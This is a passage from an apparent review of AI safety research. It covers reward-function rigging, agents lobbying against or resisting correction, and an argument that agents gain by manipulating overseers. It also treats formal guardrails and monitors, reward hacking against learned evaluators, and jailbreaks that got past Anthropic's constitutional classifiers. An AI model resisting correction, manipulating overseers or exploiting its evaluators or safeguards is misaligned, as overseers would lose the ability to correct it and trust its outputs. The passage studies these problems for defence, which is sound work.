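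The other method uses a counterfactual, which Armstrong and colleagues illustrate with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward function that somebody will write in the envelope an hour from now can write its own. If it is told instead to maximize the one people would have written had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. More generally, designers choose a fixed, safe policy, and the agent optimizes the reward function that would have resulted from following that policy. In the grid world, the safe policy was to walk to the mother. Because the agent knew that she would recommend medicine, it went directly to the stethoscope and earned 0.9 points.

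This agent has to predict how people would behave in a hypothetical world, and it may ignore corrections that they would make only in the real one. Suppose the warehouse robot's safe policy is to stay parked at the service dock. A technician sees the robot nearly hit someone and raises the penalty for close passes. If the robot had stayed parked, there would have been no near miss and the technician would not have raised the penalty, so the robot may disregard the increase.

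Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process therefore has to be largely right from the start, and correctability was supposed to relax that requirement. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if nobody will ever change that process, so it has no reason to resist if people replace the process with a better one.

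### A permanent container and a replaceable payload

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) divides the reward function into two layers, a payload and a container. The payload holds the current goals and constraints, and authorized people can replace it through a terminal. The container is permanent and calculates the agent's reward from the current payload, adding a balancing term whenever the payload changes.

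Holtman illustrates the need for this term with a simulated car factory that makes 10 cars per step for 25 steps. The first payload gives 2 points for a petrol car and 1 for an electric car. After six steps, the public turns against petrol cars and uploads a payload that gives −2 for petrol and 1 for electric. The factory's agent foresees this and can build nine petrol cars in a step instead of 10, using the remaining resources to lobby for a delay. If each round of lobbying delays the change by two steps, the agent gives up 2 points and gains 20. Without the balancing term, the agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, and with enough influence it prevented the change altogether.

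In the earlier paper, Holtman tried to remove this incentive by adjusting the points electric cars would earn after the change. At one level of lobbying power, a value of exactly 2 removed it. At 1.5 the agent lobbied to delay the change, and at 2.5 it lobbied to bring it forward. Designers would have to find the right value before switching the agent on, because the agent could also lobby over a value chosen later.

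The container calculates the compensation itself. When payload p gives way to payload i, the reward for that step is

reward under i + V(p) − V(i)

where V is the total the agent could expect from then on if that payload stayed in force. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, 19 more steps of petrol cars would earn 19 × 20 = 380, and 19 steps of electric cars would earn 190. The agent therefore receives a one-time payment of 190 and ends up with 380 either way. Lobbying still costs 2 points per round but now gains nothing. With the balancing term, the agent did no lobbying at any level of influence that Holtman tested, and it switched to electric cars as soon as the new payload arrived.

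Holtman proves that, until an update comes, the agent acts exactly as if its current payload would last forever, as does the agent that ignores future changes. But it still has a reason to protect the container, so an error there would be much harder to correct than an error in the payload.

Holtman lists several problems that the proof does not cover. The agent might take the terminal apart for useful components, build other agents that have no terminal, or scrap equipment that the current payload doesn't need but a later one would.

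### Human override as a cost

*The Veto Variable* argues that an agent will count the possibility of human override as a cost whatever its goal is. This is an argument about incentives and not a design. If people override the agent with probability v, and this costs it an average of L, the expected cost is

d = v × L

An agent is pursuing a goal worth 100 points, and there is a 5% chance that people will override it, which would reduce its score by 80. The possibility of an override lowers its expected score by 4 points, so the agent would prefer that people were less likely to intervene.

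The paper acknowledges that its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. The agent must be certain of its goal and expect people never to catch its mistakes. If it expected its overseers to save it 6 points by catching errors, it would gain a net 2 points from oversight. This reasoning extends the off-switch game to cover errors in carrying out the goal as well as errors about the goal itself. The argument establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size. With a 0.1% chance of override, the expected loss falls to 0.08 points, and an agent would have little reason to put much effort into avoiding it.

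The more original part of the argument concerns an agent with good intentions. If it maximizes total human welfare, it has no reason to destroy humanity, but it could still gain by manipulating its overseers. The paper estimates that the leading AI laboratories and their regulators employ roughly 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people, so even if manipulation wiped out all of their welfare, the total would fall by only about 0.00025%. The paper accepts that this argument fails if everyone is worse off when nobody can hold the agent to account, or if the agent's goal forbids manipulation outright.

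The paper's author tested whether AI systems could work out the basic incentive for themselves by giving eight leading models the premises and asking what followed. Six derived the full argument in most of their attempts. But the premises already stated that override had no corrective value, so the result shows that the models can follow the reasoning, not that they believe this about their own overseers. The author conjectures that agents will usually be certain that override has no corrective value, but concedes that present evidence points the other way.

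The argument implies that designers should build agents that expect correction to be useful. This may become harder as agents improve, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes has less to gain from people who catch them. The robot that was 99% sure of its shortcut, for example, had little to gain by waiting.

### Who holds the key

Correctability helps only if the right people make the corrections. Holtman proves that, under certain conditions, the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal used to correct it. It therefore has no reason to keep either its owners or a thief away from the terminal. Stopping a thief requires a separate safeguard, such as signed updates, and somebody must decide whose signatures to accept.

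Who should be able to correct the system may depend on the kind of correction. Anyone working near the warehouse robot should probably be able to stop it, because an unnecessary stop means only a few missed deliveries. Far fewer people should be able to change the penalty for entering the packing area, since a bad change could go unnoticed for weeks. An agent may also respond differently to these two kinds of correction. *The Veto Variable* points out that the off-switch game gives an agent a reason to accept shutdown but less assurance that it will accept a new goal.

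Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing the task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the company's models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the draft is not yet evidence of how the models will behave.

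Developers can usually change their own models, and a recent US court case shows that a customer may see this as a threat. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) explains that the dispute began when the company sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law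 was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

A developer with the access to repair a faulty evaluator can use the same access to change a system that a customer relies on. The customer could insist that the developer give up this access on delivery, but the customer would then need its own experts to find and fix mistakes. They could instead agree that both must approve every change, but then either could block an urgent repair.

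## Can prohibited states be written down and checked by proof?

Designers would have less need to correct an evaluator if they could state its prohibitions exactly and prove that the system will never break them. Engineers already do this for some machines. But a proof applies only to a description of the machine and its surroundings, and people have to write that description and keep it accurate.

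### Exact and inexact rules

A formal specification is a requirement in a language with exact rules, so that any full record of a system's behavior either satisfies or violates it. "The tank never overflows" is easy to express this way because it concerns a single number that a gauge can measure. For a 100-liter tank, the specification is

G(level < 100)

The G comes from temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. G means "at every step", and another operator, X, means "at the next step".

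The warehouse robot's main rule can be written just as exactly, as G(person in packing area → robot outside packing area), where the arrow means "if … then". In practice, though, "person" means whatever the vest detector recognizes.

Both rules are safety specifications, which require that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at a definite step and nothing later can undo it, so a monitor can detect it. "Every parcel eventually arrives" is a different kind of requirement, because a parcel that is missing today might still arrive tomorrow.

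"Nobody is harmed" is much harder to formalize. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that people disagree about borderline cases of harm and that whether an action is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. To stop a chatbot from giving harmful advice, designers would need a detailed model of what happens when people follow it. They could instead prohibit advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.

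Designers often settle for a proxy they can measure. For example, they could forbid the robot from touching anyone at more than walking speed. This would prevent most injuries in ordinary driving. But a robot searching for the fastest plan might block a fire exit or slowly pin someone against a shelf without breaking the rule. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. A proof that the robot obeys the rule would not prevent either outcome.

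A rule for a whole system can be easier to write than rules for its parts. For example, engineers can specify how far a car must stay from any object on the road, even though nobody can specify exactly which images show a pedestrian.

### Shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to enforce such rules on an agent that learns by trial and error. A program called a shield computes in advance which actions are safe in each situation, and the agent can choose freely among them. The shield requires a specification and a simplified model of the environment, but no information about how the agent learns.

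Their example is a 100-liter hot-water tank whose agent opens and closes an inflow valve to save energy. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 liters flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 liters flow out each second, whatever the valve's setting. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The specification includes

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

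where ∧ means "and". The second line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps, and a matching line covers opening.

The shield must allow for the worst case, in which water enters at 2 liters per second and none leaves. If the agent opens the valve at 93 liters, the level can reach 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 in the three seconds before the valve may close again. At 94 liters it could reach 100, which the specification forbids, so the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 liters. The agent also may not close the valve below 4 liters, because the tank could lose 3 liters before the valve reopened. A valve that took three seconds to close would create a similar limit. If water entered at the full rate throughout, closing would have to begin by 94 liters to stop the water exactly at the brim.

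For more complicated rules, a computer finds these limits by treating the problem as a game between the agent and its environment:

1. It combines the specification and the model into a list of possible situations. The tank has 602.
2. It marks every situation that breaks a rule.
3. It marks every situation from which the environment could force the agent into a marked one, and repeats this until there are no more to mark.
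4. In each remaining situation, it permits only the actions that lead to another unmarked situation whatever the environment does.

The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Both methods protect the system during and after training. But an agent whose unsafe choices are replaced may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay in place.

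Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation in any environment that fits the model. They also prove that it blocks only actions that could, according to the model, lead to a violation.

Suppose someone installs a stronger pump, delivering 3 liters per second, and nobody updates the model. The shield still lets the agent open the valve at 93 liters, so the level can rise to 93 + 3 × 3 = 102 and the tank can overflow, though the proof contains no mistake. In step 2, the computer counts any situation that contradicts the model as a win for the shield, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. Putting the shield out of the agent's reach would not prevent the overflow, since nobody has tampered with it.

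The designers could have assumed an inflow of up to 3 liters per second from the start. The shield would then have blocked opening above 90 liters, and the tank would have been safe with either pump. But the agent would have had less room to save energy, and a pump that delivered more than 3 liters per second would have made this model wrong too.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to much more capable systems. They call their program "guaranteed safe AI" and, like Anderson, argue that testing alone cannot provide strong guarantees. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. The program has three components, each of which can be more or less rigorous:

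| Component | Purpose | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of the AI's outputs | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that experts have fully audited, or that follows provably from the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | Written instructions that another AI interprets | Formal rules that people have audited |
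| Verifier | Checks the AI against the other two | Improvised tests | A proof, or a proven upper limit on the chance of a violation |

An agent can completely satisfy a safety specification, unlike an open-ended reward. If the specification requires keeping a tank below 100 liters, an agent whose plan does so gains nothing by pushing the level lower, so it has less reason to look for strange ways to improve its score.

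The guarantee can also take doubt about the world model into account. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.1%, this minimum probability is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Even if the proof is perfect, a small uncertainty about the model can quickly weaken the guarantee as the number of steps grows.

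### Criticisms and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could rule out certain flaws in the code but could not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. An analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

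Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. The tank's model gives a range that includes the true inflow, without predicting the exact value. Computer scientists call this a sound over-approximation, meaning that the model allows for everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. Ammann would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a cautious backup if observations contradict the model. In the tank example, a rise of 3 liters in one second would reveal the stronger pump.

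The two sides disagree most about biology and human behavior. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating the human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and adds that much of human biology is still unknown.

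Ammann answers that designers can ask the simpler question of whether any of a virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. If none can, the virus cannot infect people, and nobody has to simulate a body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, much as the cautious tank model rejects some harmless valve openings. It would also miss some dangers, such as a virus that destroyed the world's wheat. Ammann concedes that a complete defense based on this idea is beyond current capabilities.

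Critics in the discussion of Ammann's post doubted that anyone could build an over-approximation that was both sound and informative. A model that allowed for every possible outcome would be sound, but it would prove nothing safe. One participant asked how to build a useful model of human psychology, or how to specify that an AI must not exploit that psychology. Ammann accepts part of this objection and considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular people do, but better suited to power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. Dalrymple and colleagues are more ambitious and include "ensuring no harm comes to humans" in the specification for a household robot, but their example does not define harm.

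Dickson also thinks the program's supporters are promising a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe considers this unfair, because a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm and the verifier can prove that the system stays below it. This makes the claim more modest, but the proof still needs a model that gives trustworthy probabilities. Ammann adds that even a guarantee covering a short period can be useful. With a backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture, designers only have to prove that the backup could still take over after the next few steps.

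### Proofs about payments

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies formal checking to AI agents that use software tools. The agent must submit each action as a form with fixed fields, such as "transfer" and an amount. Ordinary code turns the form into a logical formula and combines it with the current state and the rules. A program called a solver then checks whether all these conditions can be true together, and the system blocks the action if they can't.

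In their main example, the state consists of the total transferred that day, o, the daily limit, ℓ, and the agent's privilege level, p. At the start, o = 0, ℓ = 500 and p = 1. The rules are

o ≤ ℓ

if ℓ ≠ 500, then p ≥ 10

Suppose the agent tries to send 600 in three transfers of 200. The first two raise the total to 400. The third would raise it to 600, which contradicts the first rule, so the system blocks it. A system that checked each transfer separately would have allowed all three. The agent cannot raise the limit first, because its privilege level is too low.

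Wu and colleagues prove that no sequence of actions can take the system into a state that breaks the rules. The starting state obeys them, and at each later step the system either blocks the action, which leaves the state unchanged, or finds the action consistent with the rules. The proof assumes that the agent cannot alter the rules or the checker, and that each form matches what the action does, with no side effects. For example, if the payment software charged the account twice, the solver would count 200 while 400 left the bank.

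The proof also depends on other details of the model. The solver approves an action if some outcome obeys the rules, which is sufficient only because each form has exactly one outcome. If the bank added an unpredictable fee of up to 10, a transfer of 495 would pass because a fee of 5 or less would keep the total within the limit, even though a higher fee would exceed it. The solver would then have to check that no possible outcome breaks a rule. The argument that splitting a payment can't get around the limit also depends on the total never falling. A "transfer" of −200 would make room for more spending, and neither rule forbids one, so the form would have to reject negative amounts.

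In tests with five language models as agents, the system classified every sequence correctly, while the accuracy of a language model acting as judge ranged from 43% to 100%. In a separate test, an agent tried for 12 rounds to move confidential data from an internal network to the public internet. It read the data, but doing so permanently marked its session, and another rule kept marked sessions off the public network.

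Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations, not statistical evidence. The perfect scores are unsurprising because every attack broke a rule that the designers had already given the solver. As they acknowledge, the system proves that no action violates the stated rules, not that every action is safe. For example, a transfer of 400 to a swindler satisfies both rules.

### What Tether proves and measures

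*Tether* addresses the problem of matching descriptions to actions by applying its rules to a command's observed effects rather than to the agent's account of the command. It sorts these effects into 11 kinds of simple action.

Each file has a sensitivity label, and Tether updates the labels as data moves between files. Suppose a company's inventory is sensitive, a status report is public, and only public files may go to an outside website. The agent uploads the report, and Tether allows it. The agent then copies the inventory over the report, and Tether changes the report's label to "sensitive". When the agent repeats the first command, Tether blocks it, which a fixed list of permitted commands could not do without also blocking the first upload.

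The developers used the proof language Lean to show that their 24-rule policy for coding agents guarantees seven properties. One is that data labeled "secret" never reach the agent's working memory if none are there at the start. The proof shows that each permitted action preserves this property, so it holds for sequences of actions of any length. A language model helped write the proofs, but nobody has to trust the model because Lean checks every step. This supports Dickson's prediction that AI would help more with proofs than with modeling the world.

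The proofs cover the simple actions but not the translation from real commands to those actions, which the developers call the "semantic contract". The guarantee also depends on the operating system, the network proxy and the software that records each command's requests. When a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that information passed between them, even if it didn't. Like the cautious model of the tank, this assumption prevents some missed violations but causes false alarms.

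The developers tested the translation by generating file operations with known effects and checking whether Tether recognized them. They also told an AI agent to get past the monitor. Early versions missed some operations, including the creation of hard links, which give a file a second name. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attacks on these versions and in none after two rounds of repairs. A proof about the policy could not have revealed these gaps, because the missed operations never reached the policy.

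In the main test, the developers replayed recorded runs from two collections of programming and system-administration tasks. They compared Tether with the automatic permission mode of Claude Code, in which a language model reviews commands:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Language model, default rules | 315 of 344 | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
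| Language model with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Most of Tether's false alarms came from edits to protected files when the task had not called for such edits. A cautious owner might want to block them anyway. In 17 cases, a command opened sensitive files while searching a large part of the disk, and Tether treated the agent as having learned their contents.

The perfect score covers only runs whose actions Tether can fully interpret. The developers excluded background processes and database operations, although Tether can detect many of these and block them or ask the user. They estimate that 28% of the runs in one collection and 22% in the other require a judgment about content that no rule about where data may go can settle, such as whether an edit to a file the agent is allowed to change is malicious. The developers also refined their policy on runs from the same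 collections, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

### Gates for self-improving systems

These checkers examine individual actions. An AI system that rewrites its own code also needs a gate that decides whether to install each new version, and one bad decision can affect everything the system does afterwards. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can approve every improvement and nothing else if the new version can be any program.

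A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The current program p outputs 0, so it scores 0. The gate V(p, q) must always stop and either approve or reject replacing p with a candidate q.

Now consider a candidate q that contains a copy of the gate. It runs V(p, q) to find out what the gate decides about q itself, then does the opposite of what the decision calls for:

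| Gate's decision | What q outputs | Score of q | The gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 0 | It approved a program that is no better than p |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | It rejected a genuine improvement |

The candidate is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate approves it, so the gate is wrong either way. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code like this. The gate cannot solve the problem by running q, because q starts by running the gate, so the two would call each other forever and the gate would never give an answer.

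The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as one program can score higher than another. It also rules out a gate that has the easier task of finding one improvement in a list that contains some. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is old and that their first theorem is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no general method can decide what programs do. Their contribution is to apply this mathematics to a system that can predict and exploit its own evaluator.

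### Random and hidden gates

Even if a gate makes random choices so that q cannot predict its decision, it cannot always stop and be wrong at most a third of the time. If it could, an ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of the gate's coin flips and count how many lead to approval. For example, if the gate flips three coins, there are eight sequences, and approval in six of them means a 75% chance. The program would approve q if the chance was at least 50%. It would never make a mistake, but the first theorem shows that no such program exists.

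Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for an attacker to construct q, but the candidate that would defeat the gate still exists. A system that submits many updates may also learn to predict the gate's decisions from earlier ones. A gate that changes its behavior over time has the same weakness, because for each state it can be in, some candidate will defeat it.

The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that always stops with a fixed answer. But the theorem doesn't show that people would make better decisions.

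### Bounded checking

The proof requires programs with no time limit. Moser and colleagues show that the guarantee holds again if the gate considers a limited number of candidates and gives each a limited time. Suppose a program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within a million steps. The gate runs the current program and every candidate for up to a million steps each, then picks a candidate that scores higher than the current program, if there is one. The program q can no longer exploit the gate, because it would have to run the whole gate first. That takes more than a million steps, so q would run out of time and score 0.

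The tank's shield avoids the theorem in a similar way. Its model has only 602 situations, so a computer can check them all.

The restored guarantee is about the timed score, which may differ from the score that matters. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the two move in opposite directions. Each version in the series answers some tasks correctly and quickly, answers others correctly but too slowly for the test, and gets the rest wrong. With six tasks, the series would be:

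| Version | Quick and correct | Slow but correct | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow answer quick and ruins another. The gate approves all three updates, correctly by its own measure, but the system ends up solving half as many tasks as it did at the start. The gate doesn't detect this loss because the ruined answers all arrive after the time limit. No version of the system runs the gate's code or tries to deceive the gate.

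Developers could detect this particular decline by occasionally testing with a longer limit. Moser and colleagues do not determine how fast the true score could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

### Gates that reject too much

The impossibility theorem rules out a gate that makes neither kind of mistake, but a gate can still avoid ever approving a bad update. Rejecting everything would achieve this, though it would also block every good update. A more useful gate would require each update to come with a proof that it is an improvement, and would check the proof mechanically. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a system, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help.

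Moser and colleagues show that for their simple score, any gate of this kind must reject infinitely many improvements, because some have no proof that the gate can check. This may be acceptable for a safety evaluator. If the warehouse rejects a good update, the robot keeps working as before, while a bad update could send it into the packing area. The theorem also concerns the worst case among all possible programs, so it doesn't show how often a gate would reject good updates in practice. Designers can reduce such rejections by allowing only the kinds of update they know how to check, such as a change to the robot's route planner that doesn't change its brakes or distance sensor.

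## Do learned evaluators stay accurate when a system optimizes against them?

Exact rules work for a tank level or a daily transfer limit. But a chatbot could break a ban on helping people make chemical weapons in too many different wordings for exact rules to cover, so developers train an evaluator on examples to detect violations. Every learned evaluator makes some mistakes. How much they matter depends on how rare violations are and whether the system being evaluated is in effect searching for the mistakes.

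### Rare violations and false alarms

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 1 in 10,000 is prohibited. An evaluator catches 99% of the prohibited actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Prohibited | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100. Better detection would barely raise this share, because the evaluator misses only one violation. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the evaluator flagged 0.01% of harmless actions instead of 1%, about half of its alarms would be real.

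Reviewing all 10,098 alarms at one minute each would take one person about four working weeks. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) analyze the same problem for regulators who use AI to monitor companies. They find that when human reviewers are scarce, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate, and a partial investment in monitoring can create a backlog instead of deterring anyone.

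A second evaluator could recheck everything the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. But two classifiers trained on the same examples will probably share many mistakes.

So far the agent has not been looking for the evaluator's errors. Now suppose the warehouse robot's planner generates 100 prohibited plans, and the evaluator independently misses each with a probability of 1%. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 plans it is over 99%. If the planner picks the plan with the best score, it will tend to pick one that the evaluator got wrong. This effect is behind Byrnes's objection to a frozen classifier inside a planner. As a result, an evaluator that misses only 1% of prohibited plans in a test can still miss nearly all of the prohibited plans that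 the robot carries out.

### How quality falls while the score rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimized a language model against a small model's scores and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

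They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as those probabilities diverge. Their distance d is its square root. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on the number of answers:

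d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

True quality, as the gold model judged it, followed the curve

d(a − bd)

where a is the rate at which quality improves at first and b determines how quickly errors in the reward model cancel the improvement. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the curve would be:

| Distance d | True quality |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

Answer quality peaks at d = 5. By d = 10 the answers are no better than the starting model's, and after that they are worse. The small reward model's score rises throughout, so developers who watched only that score would see no reason to stop.

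These values of a and b make the arithmetic easy, but reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question. With b = 0.25, quality would peak at d = 2, or about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from tests with up to 1,000 answers, then found that it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting curve was d(a − b log d), and quality both improves and declines over a greater distance.

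Normally distributed error in the reward model would not by itself explain the decline. If the model's score were true quality plus noise, and both were normally distributed with equal variance, quality would still rise by half a point for each extra point of score. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or something else is going wrong. One possibility is that optimization leads to unusual answers on which the reward model is systematically wrong.

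Larger reward models and more training data both produced better answers. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but in these tests the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. More reassuringly, a language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion. However, they tested only these two sizes, and both are tiny by current standards.

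The gold model is itself a learned evaluator, so the curves show how far the small models drifted from it, not from human judgment. Human raters might disagree with the gold model about the strange answers that heavy optimization produces.

### Newer reward models

Some methods train directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the trained model can still exploit whatever the comparisons failed to capture.

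Researchers still cannot predict how far a system can optimize against a new reward model before the model becomes inaccurate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the effect of more preference data, and describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal.

Recent experiments find the same gap between score and quality, though quality doesn't always fall. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested process reward models, which grade each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Language models trained against them earned near-perfect scores while the accuracy of their answers stagnated. Part of the gain in score came from stylistic shortcuts. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the simpler example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing an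 apology.

Robots' visual evaluators have the same problem. *CriticHack* (2026) studied a visual reward model on tasks that depend on objects' positions and colors, which vision-language models are known to confuse. Evaluation did not reveal the model's errors on the cases that optimization then amplified. Similarly, the warehouse robot's detector could do well on a thousand ordinary photographs but fail in the one aisle where the shortcut is.

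The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback as the system changes slows the decline, but that each round helps less than the one before. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead adapts the reward model continually, using the language model's internal states, which differ noticeably when that model is exploiting the score.

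The problem may also affect the newest commercial models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is a commentator's impression rather than a measurement, but it is what one would expect from the curve for a model trained heavily against learned graders.

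### Constitutional classifiers

The best published results for a learned safety evaluator come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which block answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers write a "constitution" that describes this material, generate artificial examples from it, and train a classifier on the examples. The main threat is a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past the model's safeguards on most questions in a field.

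*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could defeat an earlier version of the system, which used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. They could spread a request over harmless-looking pieces or have the model answer in coded language, which the answer classifier had trouble with because it never saw the prompt. The earlier version also refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computation by 23%. The new version replaces the prompt classifier with an "exchange classifier" that reads the prompt and answer together, so it no longer needs a separate answer classifier.

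This was more accurate but cost about 50% more. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it that flags about 10% of traffic, and only those exchanges go to the more accurate one. Since a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal, the first classifier can have a high rate of false alarms.

Anthropic paid people to attack each system and try to get detailed answers to eight prohibited questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

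| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (exchange classifier = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 67 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 100 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 19 |

The latest version also uses the language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while writing. A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of those numbers, checks every exchange. This takes almost no extra compute because the model has already produced the activations. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. The two make somewhat different mistakes, so they do better together than either would alone.

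This version used less than a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute and flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, the example of a million actions would produce 500 alarms instead of 10,098. If 99 of the 500 were real, about one alarm in five would point to a violation. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

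The comparison is approximate because the questions and payments changed between tests, and Anthropic ran the tests on its own system. Failing to find a universal jailbreak also doesn't mean that none exists. Paid attackers also found none that fully defeated the two-stage system, but experts outside that program later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

These classifiers probably hold up better than reward models partly because they cover one narrow subject, whereas a reward model has to judge what makes any answer good. Human attackers also learn slowly from refusals, while reinforcement learning scores every attempt and adjusts the model to raise the score. Evading the classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised difficult science exam questions in two ways similar to the attacks, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from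 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and 49% with the other. The classifiers might do worse if developers also used them as a training signal, since a model can learn to evade even detectors that read its internal activations.

### Judging safety research

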